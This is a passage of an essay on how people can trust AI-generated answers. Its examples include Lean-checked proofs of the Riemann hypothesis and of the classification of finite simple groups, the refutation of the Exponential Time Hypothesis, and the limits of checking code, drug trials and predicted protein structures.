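The Riemann zeta function, $\zeta(s)$, is the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ wherever that sum is finite, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other complex number except 1. The points where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on a single line. Mathlib's version comes to this:

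$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \text{ and } s \neq 1, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Mathlib must have a value everywhere. Mathlib needs a value for $x/0$ for the same reason. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement in March 2025, 20 months before Alpöge and Claude completed their proof, so neither of them could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

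Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. By the evening of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms. He writes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes on a large computer, and that another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. He used a newer version of con-leche because the copy that came with Lean could not process one kind of definition in the proof.

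The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The statement came from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. To check that the code proved the right theorem, community members put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several checkers then accepted the proof. They used an exported copy with no executable commands, in case somebody had hidden malicious code in the original.

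Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks, which also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a related family of functions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the official kernel accepted every file and that nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. He also explained, as no kernel can, why the formal statements mean what mathematicians mean by the two hypotheses.

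On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with identical statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. By the next day, Rubinstein had checked it with six kernels in a five-hour run. The shorter version is easier to check and study, but it gives people little extra reason to believe the theorem, because the checkers had already gone through the long one.

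Someone who distrusts Anthropic could object that its AI was used throughout this chain. Claude found most of the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Sources that share a flaw can make correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong together, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems. But Sutherland published the exported proof, a digital fingerprint to show that a copy is complete, and the commands for checking it. Anyone who can rent a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory can therefore check the proof without Claude by running nanoda, which doesn't come from Anthropic.

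On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. A layperson could not have told which proof to believe by reading them. She needed someone who could follow the mathematics of Masullo's proof, or an AI system she trusted to do so, whereas for Alpöge's she needed someone to run a program and report the result honestly.

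Most people who believe the result read about it in the news and haven't run the checks themselves. They rely on journalists to report what the Lean community found, on dozens of strangers to have run the checks, on programmers to have written sound checkers, and on a few number theorists to have read the statement correctly. This is still testimony, much of it from experts. But none of these people had to follow the proof, and those who ran the checks would have been publicly embarrassed if someone else had got a different result.

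### A longer proof, with errors in it

The classification of finite simple groups is a better test of what formal checking adds, because mathematicians had already taken experts' word for it for decades. The original proof that the list of these algebraic building blocks is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a formal version. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

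Translating the articles exposed mistakes in them. Most were small, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom called 34 of them noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a proof that Walter published in 1986 relied on a claim that fails for a group called PSL₂(49). Axiom's team worked with two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to close the gap with a new result, which they proved using a theory Solomon had developed in 1976. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that their formal proof takes this alternative route.

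According to *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook 2026), the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. This partly vindicates the old system, since mathematicians who took their colleagues' word for the classification ended up with a true belief. But that belief may not have been knowledge. If a chain of testimony gives knowledge only when somebody in it has good evidence, then for about forty years people who relied on Walter's proof had a true belief without knowledge, unless another argument in the literature could have replaced the proof. Referees and readers missed the mistake, or at least didn't make it widely known, and it came out when somebody had to write down every step.

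The formal version has its own weakness, which lies in the statement of the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, using definitions that many people have read. But to state the classification, Axiom had to define every group on the list, including the 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard says on Xena that the relevant definitions are in about 5,600 lines of code. This code is part of Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote, and in November he had not met anyone who said they had carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups.

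He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. The hard part of the classification is to show that no finite simple group is missing from the list. If the agents had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real one would probably have been missing, and they could not have proved the theorem. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is so loose that it lets in groups that don't belong. A loose definition would make it easier to prove that nothing was missing, just as the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem was easier to prove. Somebody who knows the sporadic groups still has to read those 5,600 lines, or work out which facts about the groups Axiom should prove as a test.

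### Is running a checker an experiment?

Hardwig required somebody at the end of a chain of testimony to have examined the evidence, but the people who certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had examined the output of programs. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, but his 265-page draft still reduces the theorem to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove outright. Does anybody in the chain know the theorem by reasoning, as mathematicians know theorems, or do they know it as a physicist knows the reading on an instrument?

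Philosophers took up this question after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in the 1970s. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Appel and Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what a proof is. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira 2017) reconstructs his argument. A traditional proof convinces people, and they can survey it (go through it and see that it works) and, in principle, write it out formally. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, so anyone who accepts it must assume that carefully written programs reliably give true results. That assumption is about a piece of equipment, and only experience can support it. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the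 first that mathematicians had known partly by experiment.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused the proof with the checking of it. A proof doesn't become a new kind of proof because I can't follow it, whether it comes from a colleague or a computer. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the four-colour proof was partly empirical but denied that this was new, because anyone who does a long calculation by hand also relies on having done it correctly. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only through experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

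In 1998, Tyler Burge gave the fullest defence of the view that the theorem is known by reason. He started with a mathematician who, partway through a long proof, relies on her memory of having proved a lemma that morning. She hasn't experimented on her brain, and her paper will not include a premise about how reliable her memory is. Burge held that reasoners are entitled to believe what they seem to remember unless they have grounds for doubt, because reasoning itself uses memory. Reading a thermometer is different because it involves more than reasoning. Burge put Appel and Haken's computer in the same category as memory. It went through the cases as they would have done, only faster, and they understood the method well enough to say what it was doing at any stage. People had to test the computer first, but those tests are not part of the proof, just as the mathematician's confidence in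 her memory is not part of hers.

Burge contrasted the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can understand. If the genius is nearly always right, others have good reason to believe him, but only because of his track record. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, compare today's AI models to the genius. They imagine a neural network that has learned to recognise which maps need only four colours, has never made a mistake in testing, and passes all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases in about a minute. The network would give mathematicians a strong reason to believe the theorem. But because nobody can say what method it uses, it hasn't done their reasoning for them, and they would not know the theorem by reason.

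Duede and Davey's solution is to have the opaque model write its proof, however long, in a formal language, and then run a proof checker whose workings people understand. At any point, people could in principle say, for example, that the checker is testing whether inference 15,435 follows by a certain rule. They then know by reason that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true, relying on the checker alone. This closely fits the case of the Riemann hypothesis, although Duede and Davey wrote before anyone had proved it.

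Two things make the fit less perfect. Appel and Haken understood their own program, but few people who believe the Riemann hypothesis could explain how nanoda works. Burge could reply that their entitlement comes through testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* lists him among the early defenders of an anti-reductionist view of testimony, like Reid's. But a reductionist will want evidence about the checker and the people who ran it, which extends the old dispute between Hume and Reid to the output of a program.

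The August bugs are more awkward for Burge. On his account, people may accept the output unless they have reason to doubt it, and the bugs gave them a reason. Lean's developers restored confidence by fixing the bugs, running other checkers and seeing whether they agreed. Con-leche's proof of correctness is mathematical, but it doesn't cover the compiler or the computer, and for those the developers relied on experience. Burge can describe this as removing a reason for doubt. But a laboratory does the same with an instrument that has given a false reading, and the Lean community behaved as Tymoczko would have advised. Neither Burge's answer nor Tymoczko's requires anyone to have followed the proof, so the replacement argument doesn't depend on which of them is right.

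### How much dependence is left

When a theorem has a formal proof, people no longer depend on whoever found the proof, or on the referees and colleagues who would once have judged it. They depend instead on the experts who write the definitions, read the statement and maintain the checkers, so premise 3 is not strictly true even here. But these experts have a smaller job. A number theorist can confirm that Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly without knowing how to prove it. Once she and others have vetted the definition of the zeta function, everyone who proves a theorem about it can use their work.

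Computer checking saves people the least work where the mathematics is newest. Buzzard describes an attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, that needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. If AI systems invent their own concepts, people will have to read new definitions for every result. They could ask another AI system whether the definitions are right, but then they would again be assessing a source instead of checking the answer.

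Checking a very large proof also takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of Lean. His own computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura reports that people are now proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and that the current way of using outside checkers will not work at that size. His team is developing checkers that can go through a proof in stages. Unless such checkers keep up with the size of proofs, the people able to check the largest ones will increasingly be employees of the companies that produce them, or people using those companies' computers.

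## Is a correct answer enough if nobody understands it?

In 1985 Lance Fortnow, a new graduate student in computer science, spent many hours on an early handwritten proof of the switching lemma. When he felt he had checked every step, he began presenting the details to his advisor, Michael Sipser, who stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He had excellent grounds for believing the lemma, but he only really understood it years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

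People who believe the Riemann hypothesis because several checkers accepted the proof are in much the same position, except that they haven't even gone through the steps. According to premise 4, they have all they need. Critics of the premise make three claims that are easily confused: understanding is valuable in itself, people need it to use answers, and people need it to work out what to ask. If only the first claim is true, people have a reason to keep studying mathematics, as they do to keep playing chess, but nobody else needs them to. Society needs people with that understanding only if it would otherwise misuse answers or ask the wrong questions.

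### Two proofs of one theorem

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example of what a proof can offer beyond the truth of the theorem. The number 5 is a sum of two squares, $2^2 + 1^2$, and so is 13, which is $3^2 + 2^2$. Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, $4^2 + 7^2$. This always happens, and one way to prove it is to multiply out both sides of an identity:

$$(a^2 + b^2)(c^2 + d^2) = (ac - bd)^2 + (ad + bc)^2$$

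Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this, but the right-hand side seems to come from nowhere. The other proof uses complex numbers, where $i$ is a square root of $-1$. The norm of $a + bi$ is $(a + bi)(a - bi)$, which equals $a^2 + b^2$, so every sum of two squares is the norm of some complex number. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so multiplying two sums of two squares gives another norm, which is also a sum of two squares.

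Both proofs establish the theorem, but a reader who has followed the second can also extend it. If she replaces $i$ with a square root of $-2$, the norm becomes $a^2 + 2b^2$, so multiplying two numbers of that form gives another. For example, 3 is $1^2 + 2 \times 1^2$, 11 is $3^2 + 2 \times 1^2$, and their product, 33, is $1^2 + 2 \times 4^2$. Klowden and Tao (2026) explain in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that readers who can see which parts of an argument are crucial and which are routine can judge how it might extend to other cases. They expect mathematicians to meet more and more proofs that AI systems found without the reasoning that people would have needed.

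An AI system could have supplied the fact about $a^2 + 2b^2$ to anyone who asked, but a person who had only multiplied out the first identity would have had little reason to ask.

### A customer who doesn't know what to order

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that mathematics can't work as a service that gives customers answers without explanations. His main reason is that people who lack crucial understanding cannot tell what they need to know. When outsiders put a question to mathematicians, it is seldom the one whose answer would help them most. For this reason, he says, applied mathematics often requires people with different expertise to work closely together.

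Suppose a hospital asks how many patients it will have on an average day, and the correct answer is 100. It opens 100 beds and runs out on nearly half of all days. It should have asked how many beds would be enough on 99 days out of 100, which is about 124 if patients arrive independently. The managers could have checked the first answer against their records and found nothing wrong, because it was correct for the question they asked.

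Cohn doubts that people can acquire more than a superficial understanding by reading or listening, so an explanation supplied with the answer might not teach the customer what to ask next. In his view, people have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, and a whole community has to do this before a discovery is of much use. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture. Even if the proof is valid, Cohn says, other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it, and it has had less impact than one would hope.

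Gowers has a happier example from his own childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He wrote down the cubes, then the differences between neighbouring cubes, then the differences between those:

```
0    1    8    27    64    125
   1    7    19    37    61
      6    12    18    24
         6     6     6
```

He found that the $n$th powers always lead to a row in which every number is $n!$, here $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem. But when his teachers covered differences years later, he understood them much better for having played with them first.

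Cohn's argument is convincing against a machine that only gives answers, but weaker against one that also asks questions. A good AI system might ask the hospital what the number is for, as a good statistician would. Cohn shows that the customer needs a partner who understands the problem, but not that the partner must be human. However, the hospital would then be relying on the system to choose the question as well as answer it, and no proof assistant can check whether a question was the right one.

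### What is a proof for?

Cohn's view of mathematics owes much to William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed by enabling people to think more clearly about mathematics, not by meeting a quota of theorems. He remarked that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want them. He thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem arose mainly because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

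Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are roughly ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved major theorems quickly, assuming that others in the field wanted answers. Within a couple of years they were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, because he was "cleaning it out". He insists that plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from, and there seemed to be little credit left for anyone else. He believes that important work in neighbouring fields would have come much sooner if people had stayed.

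When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to explain how he thought and sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers found the notes inspiring but told him they had spent weeks working out single passages.

The story of foliations shows that a supply of correct theorems can leave a field with fewer people able to extend them. But this is one man's recollection of one field, and no machine in the 1970s could continue the work after the students left.

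*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston often forget he was defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used him as an example when they criticised mathematicians for announcing insights without publishing complete proofs. Their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* said that he had described the kind of understanding a teacher might want to give students, and had avoided discussing the reliability of the written record. Lean has largely met their concern about reliability, but the way it does so doesn't help with Thurston's concern about understanding.

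In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis argues that mathematicians gave their greatest rewards for theorems because theorems were a good proxy for new concepts. Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, made his name by settling a well-known conjecture about symmetry groups, but he considers the definition he invented along the way a better piece of work than the proof. Nobody gives out prizes for definitions, because their value is hard to judge. But people could rarely solve a hard problem without inventing a new concept, so a committee that rewarded the solution usually rewarded the concept too. Once AI can solve problems without leaving behind concepts that people can use, the committee can no longer assume that a prize for a solution also rewards a useful concept.

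Bessis gives the example of a company whose AI system finished formalizing the sphere-packing proof in 200,000 lines of correct Lean. Experts in formal mathematics did not want to add the code to Mathlib, because it lacked general definitions that others could build on. Alex Kontorovich uses the term "canonization" for the missing work of turning a one-off formal proof into something reusable. So even people who write proofs for a computer need more than correctness. Bessis thought AI could do almost none of this work. Since then, Claude has helped produce a far shorter version of the Riemann proof, which suggests some progress, although a shorter proof isn't necessarily reusable.

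Bessis had also imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and wondered what mathematicians would say. When the real proof appeared, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede gave one answer in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because proofs give them reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since readers can in principle check the argument for themselves. This requires a proof that people can understand and share, whereas a computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands.

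The Riemann hypothesis is proved either way, but De Toffoli and Duede's point is about what people get from the proof. If someone only wants to know whether a theorem is true, running a checker is often better than reading the proof, since readers overlooked the gap in Walter's proof for decades. Reading gives her ideas she can apply elsewhere. Weatherall and Wolfson draw a sharper distinction in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that a proof can be formalizable without having epistemic value, and vice versa. This explains why mathematicians feel a loss, but it counts against premise 4 only if other people also lose something because they rely on mathematicians to use those ideas.

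### Partial understanding is nothing new

Timothy Nguyen doubts that the loss is as new as it seems. In Proofs and Prompts, he points out that mathematicians have changed their standards of understanding, and even of proof, many times. They began with geometric constructions, moved on to symbolic calculation and numerical algorithms, and later accepted proofs by computer. No one can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury".

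Fortnow's experience supports this. He gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his own field, and some proofs that he does follow use theorems from other fields that he simply accepts. But he could trust the people who proved those results and others who, he hoped, had read the proofs. Each mathematician can get by without understanding most of mathematics because somebody else understands it, and it doesn't follow that mathematicians could get by if nobody did. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, so he isn't proposing to do without them.

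In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics with brains much like those of cave-dwellers. They can because earlier scientists found abstractions, which let people use a result without going through everything behind it. For example, somebody who knows that norms multiply doesn't need to remember the identity about sums of squares. Barak expects AI systems to compress their own discoveries in the same way. People may then skip some steps of a proof, as they already skip checking a computer's multiplication of large numbers.

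This is a good answer to the claim that people can't use what they don't fully understand. It doesn't address Cohn's point about questions, on which Barak partly agrees. He recalls that in 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy saw no military use for number theory or relativity. People have since used number theory in cryptography and relativity in GPS. Barak argues that because such uses are unpredictable and can take decades to appear, nobody could quickly verify that a community of artificial scholars was as valuable as the human one it replaced. He admits to a bias in favour of science that people do out of curiosity.

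Gowers declined to sign the medallists' declaration because not all mathematicians put understanding first, and he thinks this variety has been good for mathematics. But AI removes one reason for seeking understanding, since people who mainly want problems solved can now get solutions without it. His research group at Cambridge had been trying to teach computers to find proofs by studying how people find them. Language models then learned to find proofs without this research. Gowers still considers the study worthwhile but admits that it has lost one of its main motivations.

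### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from October 2026 shows what people could do with a bare answer and what they needed understanding for. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all $2^n$ settings always works. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$, so no method is fundamentally better than trying every setting. Computer scientists used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

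On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Apart from a much smaller factor, it takes time

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

As $n$ grows, $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ however small $c$ is. The announcement came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

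Two days later, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) already mentioned follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had aimed for simplicity over the best bound. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to readers who wanted to understand the argument. Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the result also gives ordinary computers a faster way to simulate idealised machines that can guess. Less than a month later, Siggy outlined the proof in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026), on a blog that also covers philosophy and origami.

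People could know that the hypothesis was false without any of this, but someone who knew only that might well have expected scheduling software, which often has to solve puzzles of this kind, to become faster. The algorithm won't make it faster. If logarithms are taken to base 2 and the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1, then with 65,536 switches $\log n$ is 16, so $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ is $4/4$, and the algorithm does no better than trying every setting. The exponent doesn't fall to half of $n$ until there are $2^{256}$ switches, or about $10^{77}$.

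The real algorithm is much worse than this. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the version with the best bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (switches and conditions). No computer could hold an input that large. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method practical solvers use today.

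People who thought a problem was hard because of the hypothesis have lost one reason for thinking so, but the problem has not become easy. The algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

People simplified the proof quickly, which is good evidence against the fear that AI's mathematics will remain opaque. But this case may not be typical, since Michael Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof is still incomplete. OpenAI also did not report in its paper how large an input must be before the new algorithm helps, which mattered most to anyone hoping to use it. Szeider thought to work it out.

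### Could AI systems do the understanding?

An AI system could probably have done Szeider's calculation, and might even have offered it unprompted. In Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but not learn to do more. If it also learns to explain theorems, apply them and suggest what to ask next, the need to understand answers is not a reason to keep human experts.

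Avigad prefers to define understanding by abilities, such as being able to see how someone might have found a proof, rather than as something only people have. Students, algorithms and neural networks could all have such abilities to some degree. Bessis expects artificial systems to eventually surpass people at making sense of mathematics as well as at proving theorems.

It is less clear how far AI systems have progressed in explaining their solutions. In September, Cohn complained that they were much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, and often produced "math slop". In October, Fortnow found that Claude wrote up results better than OpenAI's unreleased model, and he recommended asking AI for help when stuck on a proof. These differences are between specific models in specific months, so it would be unwise to base a case for human experts on them.

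A more durable argument concerns who decides which questions are worth asking. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) writes that people choose their own problems and favour the solutions they like best. His example is a lecture by Bernhard Riemann, on a subject Carl Friedrich Gauss picked from three Riemann had offered. In it Riemann introduced a new way of thinking about curved spaces, which became essential to Einstein's general relativity decades later. Avigad argues that no reinforcement learning set-up could have scored Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and took too long to arrive.

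But no university could have scored them in advance either, and Riemann still gave the lecture. A model might likewise come up with an idea whose value nobody had trained it to recognise. Avigad's claim that the choice belongs to people is more convincing. Whether the hospital should accept running out of beds one day in a hundred depends on what its patients and staff want, and its managers have to understand the problem well enough to see that they are making that choice. They don't need to be able to derive the figure of 124. So premise 4 is false as stated, but people might need much less understanding than an expert has if they have an AI system that explains things well and can tell when it doesn't.

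### Lithium and extra heartbeats

Outside mathematics, people use many answers that nobody can fully explain. Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend ten billion dollars on computing a solution to the equations for containing plasma if that brought fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood it for another century or two. Engineers could run the reactor to find out whether it worked. Bessis wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis.

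Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without knowing exactly how it acts on the brain. Trials have shown that it makes relapses less likely, and that answer is enough for patients who want to know whether it works. But understanding how the body handles lithium helps doctors prescribe it safely. Too much is toxic, and the kidneys remove it from the blood. A doctor who knows this can foresee the danger if a patient becomes dehydrated or takes ibuprofen, which can slow that removal. A complete list of warnings would protect the patient just as well, but someone would need this kind of knowledge to write it.

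A correct answer can do harm when it answers the wrong question. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Many prescribed encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed the extra beats, without knowing whether they also kept patients alive. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. In the results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

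This is the mistake that Cohn describes, but experts made it because they thought they understood. A better grasp of the heart might have made them suspicious sooner, and an AI system might also have suggested the better question. But neither the experts nor an AI system could have answered it with confidence without a trial that gave some patients the drugs and others a placebo, and counted the deaths.

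## What takes the place of proof outside mathematics?

The trial that showed encainide and flecainide were dangerous enrolled about 1,500 heart patients, and the drugs killed some of them. No proof could have replaced the trial, because the question was what the drugs do to people. Most questions outside mathematics are also about the world, so whether people can tell good answers from bad ones without experts depends on what it takes to test them.

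People check answers in five main ways, and the times and costs here are only rough:

| Kind of check | Example | Time | Cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | The factors of a large number | Seconds to hours | Often a few dollars or less | Anyone who can run a program, once somebody has stated the question correctly |
| Running it | A program that sorts invoices | Minutes to weeks | Low, unless failure does harm | Users can test what it does, programmers how it works |
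| Experiment or trial | Whether a drug prevents heart attacks | Weeks to years | Thousands to many millions of dollars | Experts with equipment, and often volunteers |
| Sources and records | Whether a statistic matches the data | Minutes to months | Low if the records are open | A careful layperson for a quotation, usually an expert for a dataset |
| Judgement or waiting | Why a war began, or whether a town will flood by 2060 | Years, or for ever | Whatever it costs to act without knowing | Experts for judgement, anyone for waiting |

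These checks are ordered by how much room they leave for argument. Anyone who disputes a multiplication can repeat it. A drug trial can give a misleading result by chance, records can be incomplete or false, and two careful historians can judge the same evidence differently. The checks are not ordered by price, since looking up a quotation is cheaper than almost any experiment.

AI systems can already answer hard questions whose answers people can check by computation. A group of physicists wrote 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes their result that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, for less than $3 a problem on average. This is good evidence for premise 2, that AI can supply the answers. But the physicists chose problems with verifiable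 answers, because nobody can grade a model on questions whose answers nobody can check. Tests like this therefore can't support premise 2 for those questions, which are also the ones that cause problems for premise 3.

### Hard to find, easy to confirm

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to confirm. Several US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the traffic on the internet, use curves derived from "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency did not explain the seeds it supplied for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that it had picked them to give itself a backdoor. People searching for the seeds' origin relied on an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds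 came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

Anyone who has the recipe can run it and compare the output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong recipe would match a given seed by chance about once in $2^{160}$ (roughly $10^{48}$) tries. Even somebody who tried a trillion trillion recipes would have practically no chance of an accidental match. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for it. The discovery makes an NSA backdoor much less plausible but doesn't exclude it, because somebody could in principle have run the generator many times and kept a seed that suited them.

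In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Its function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anyone with access to the databases can confirm that the sequences are there, but to learn what the enzymes do, biologists have to make them, put them into cells and see what changes. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall contrasts proofs, which people can check against formal rules, with predicted protein functions, which they have to test in a living system.

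Such tests are too expensive to run on everything that AI predicts. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), finding one protein's structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and costs about $100,000, while a free database offers 200 million structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. At that price, checking them all would cost about $20 trillion. Biologists check the structures that matter most to them, and for the rest they assess the source, relying on AlphaFold's record.

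### When the program runs

Someone who asks an AI system for a program can usually find out within minutes whether it does what she wanted. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes how he had AI systems build a whole mobile app and never read the code himself. He tested whether he could do each task the app was meant for, and he reported that the text on one screen was too small to read at a glance. The AI systems also explained why they had built the app as they did. He could read and dispute their reasons, but he admits that only someone else could have verified them.

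An app can pass every test of this kind and still store passwords where a thief could read them. Running a program reveals a fault only if the fault has a visible effect during the run. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 uses, a hundred trials will miss it about 90% of the time. Lumbroso mentions a setting in another of his projects that can make a computer run out of memory, with symptoms that could look like almost anything, so even a user who sees the failure may not trace it to the setting.

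Programmers therefore don't judge code only by whether it runs. In October, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them (accept them into the official version). Maintainers have to keep working with the code, so they care whether other people can read it and whether it will cause trouble later. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). So although AI systems write most of the leading labs' code, even a leading model often writes code that an expert would not accept, for reasons that a customer who only runs the program might never notice.

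Tests can also fail correct code. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February that this older benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training and partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Like the statement of a theorem in Lean, a test is only as good as its author's idea of what the program should do. A customer can ask the AI system to write the tests too, but if it misinterprets her request, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake. For most programs this doesn't matter much, because she can complain and get a new version the same day.

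### A one-terawatt fusion plant

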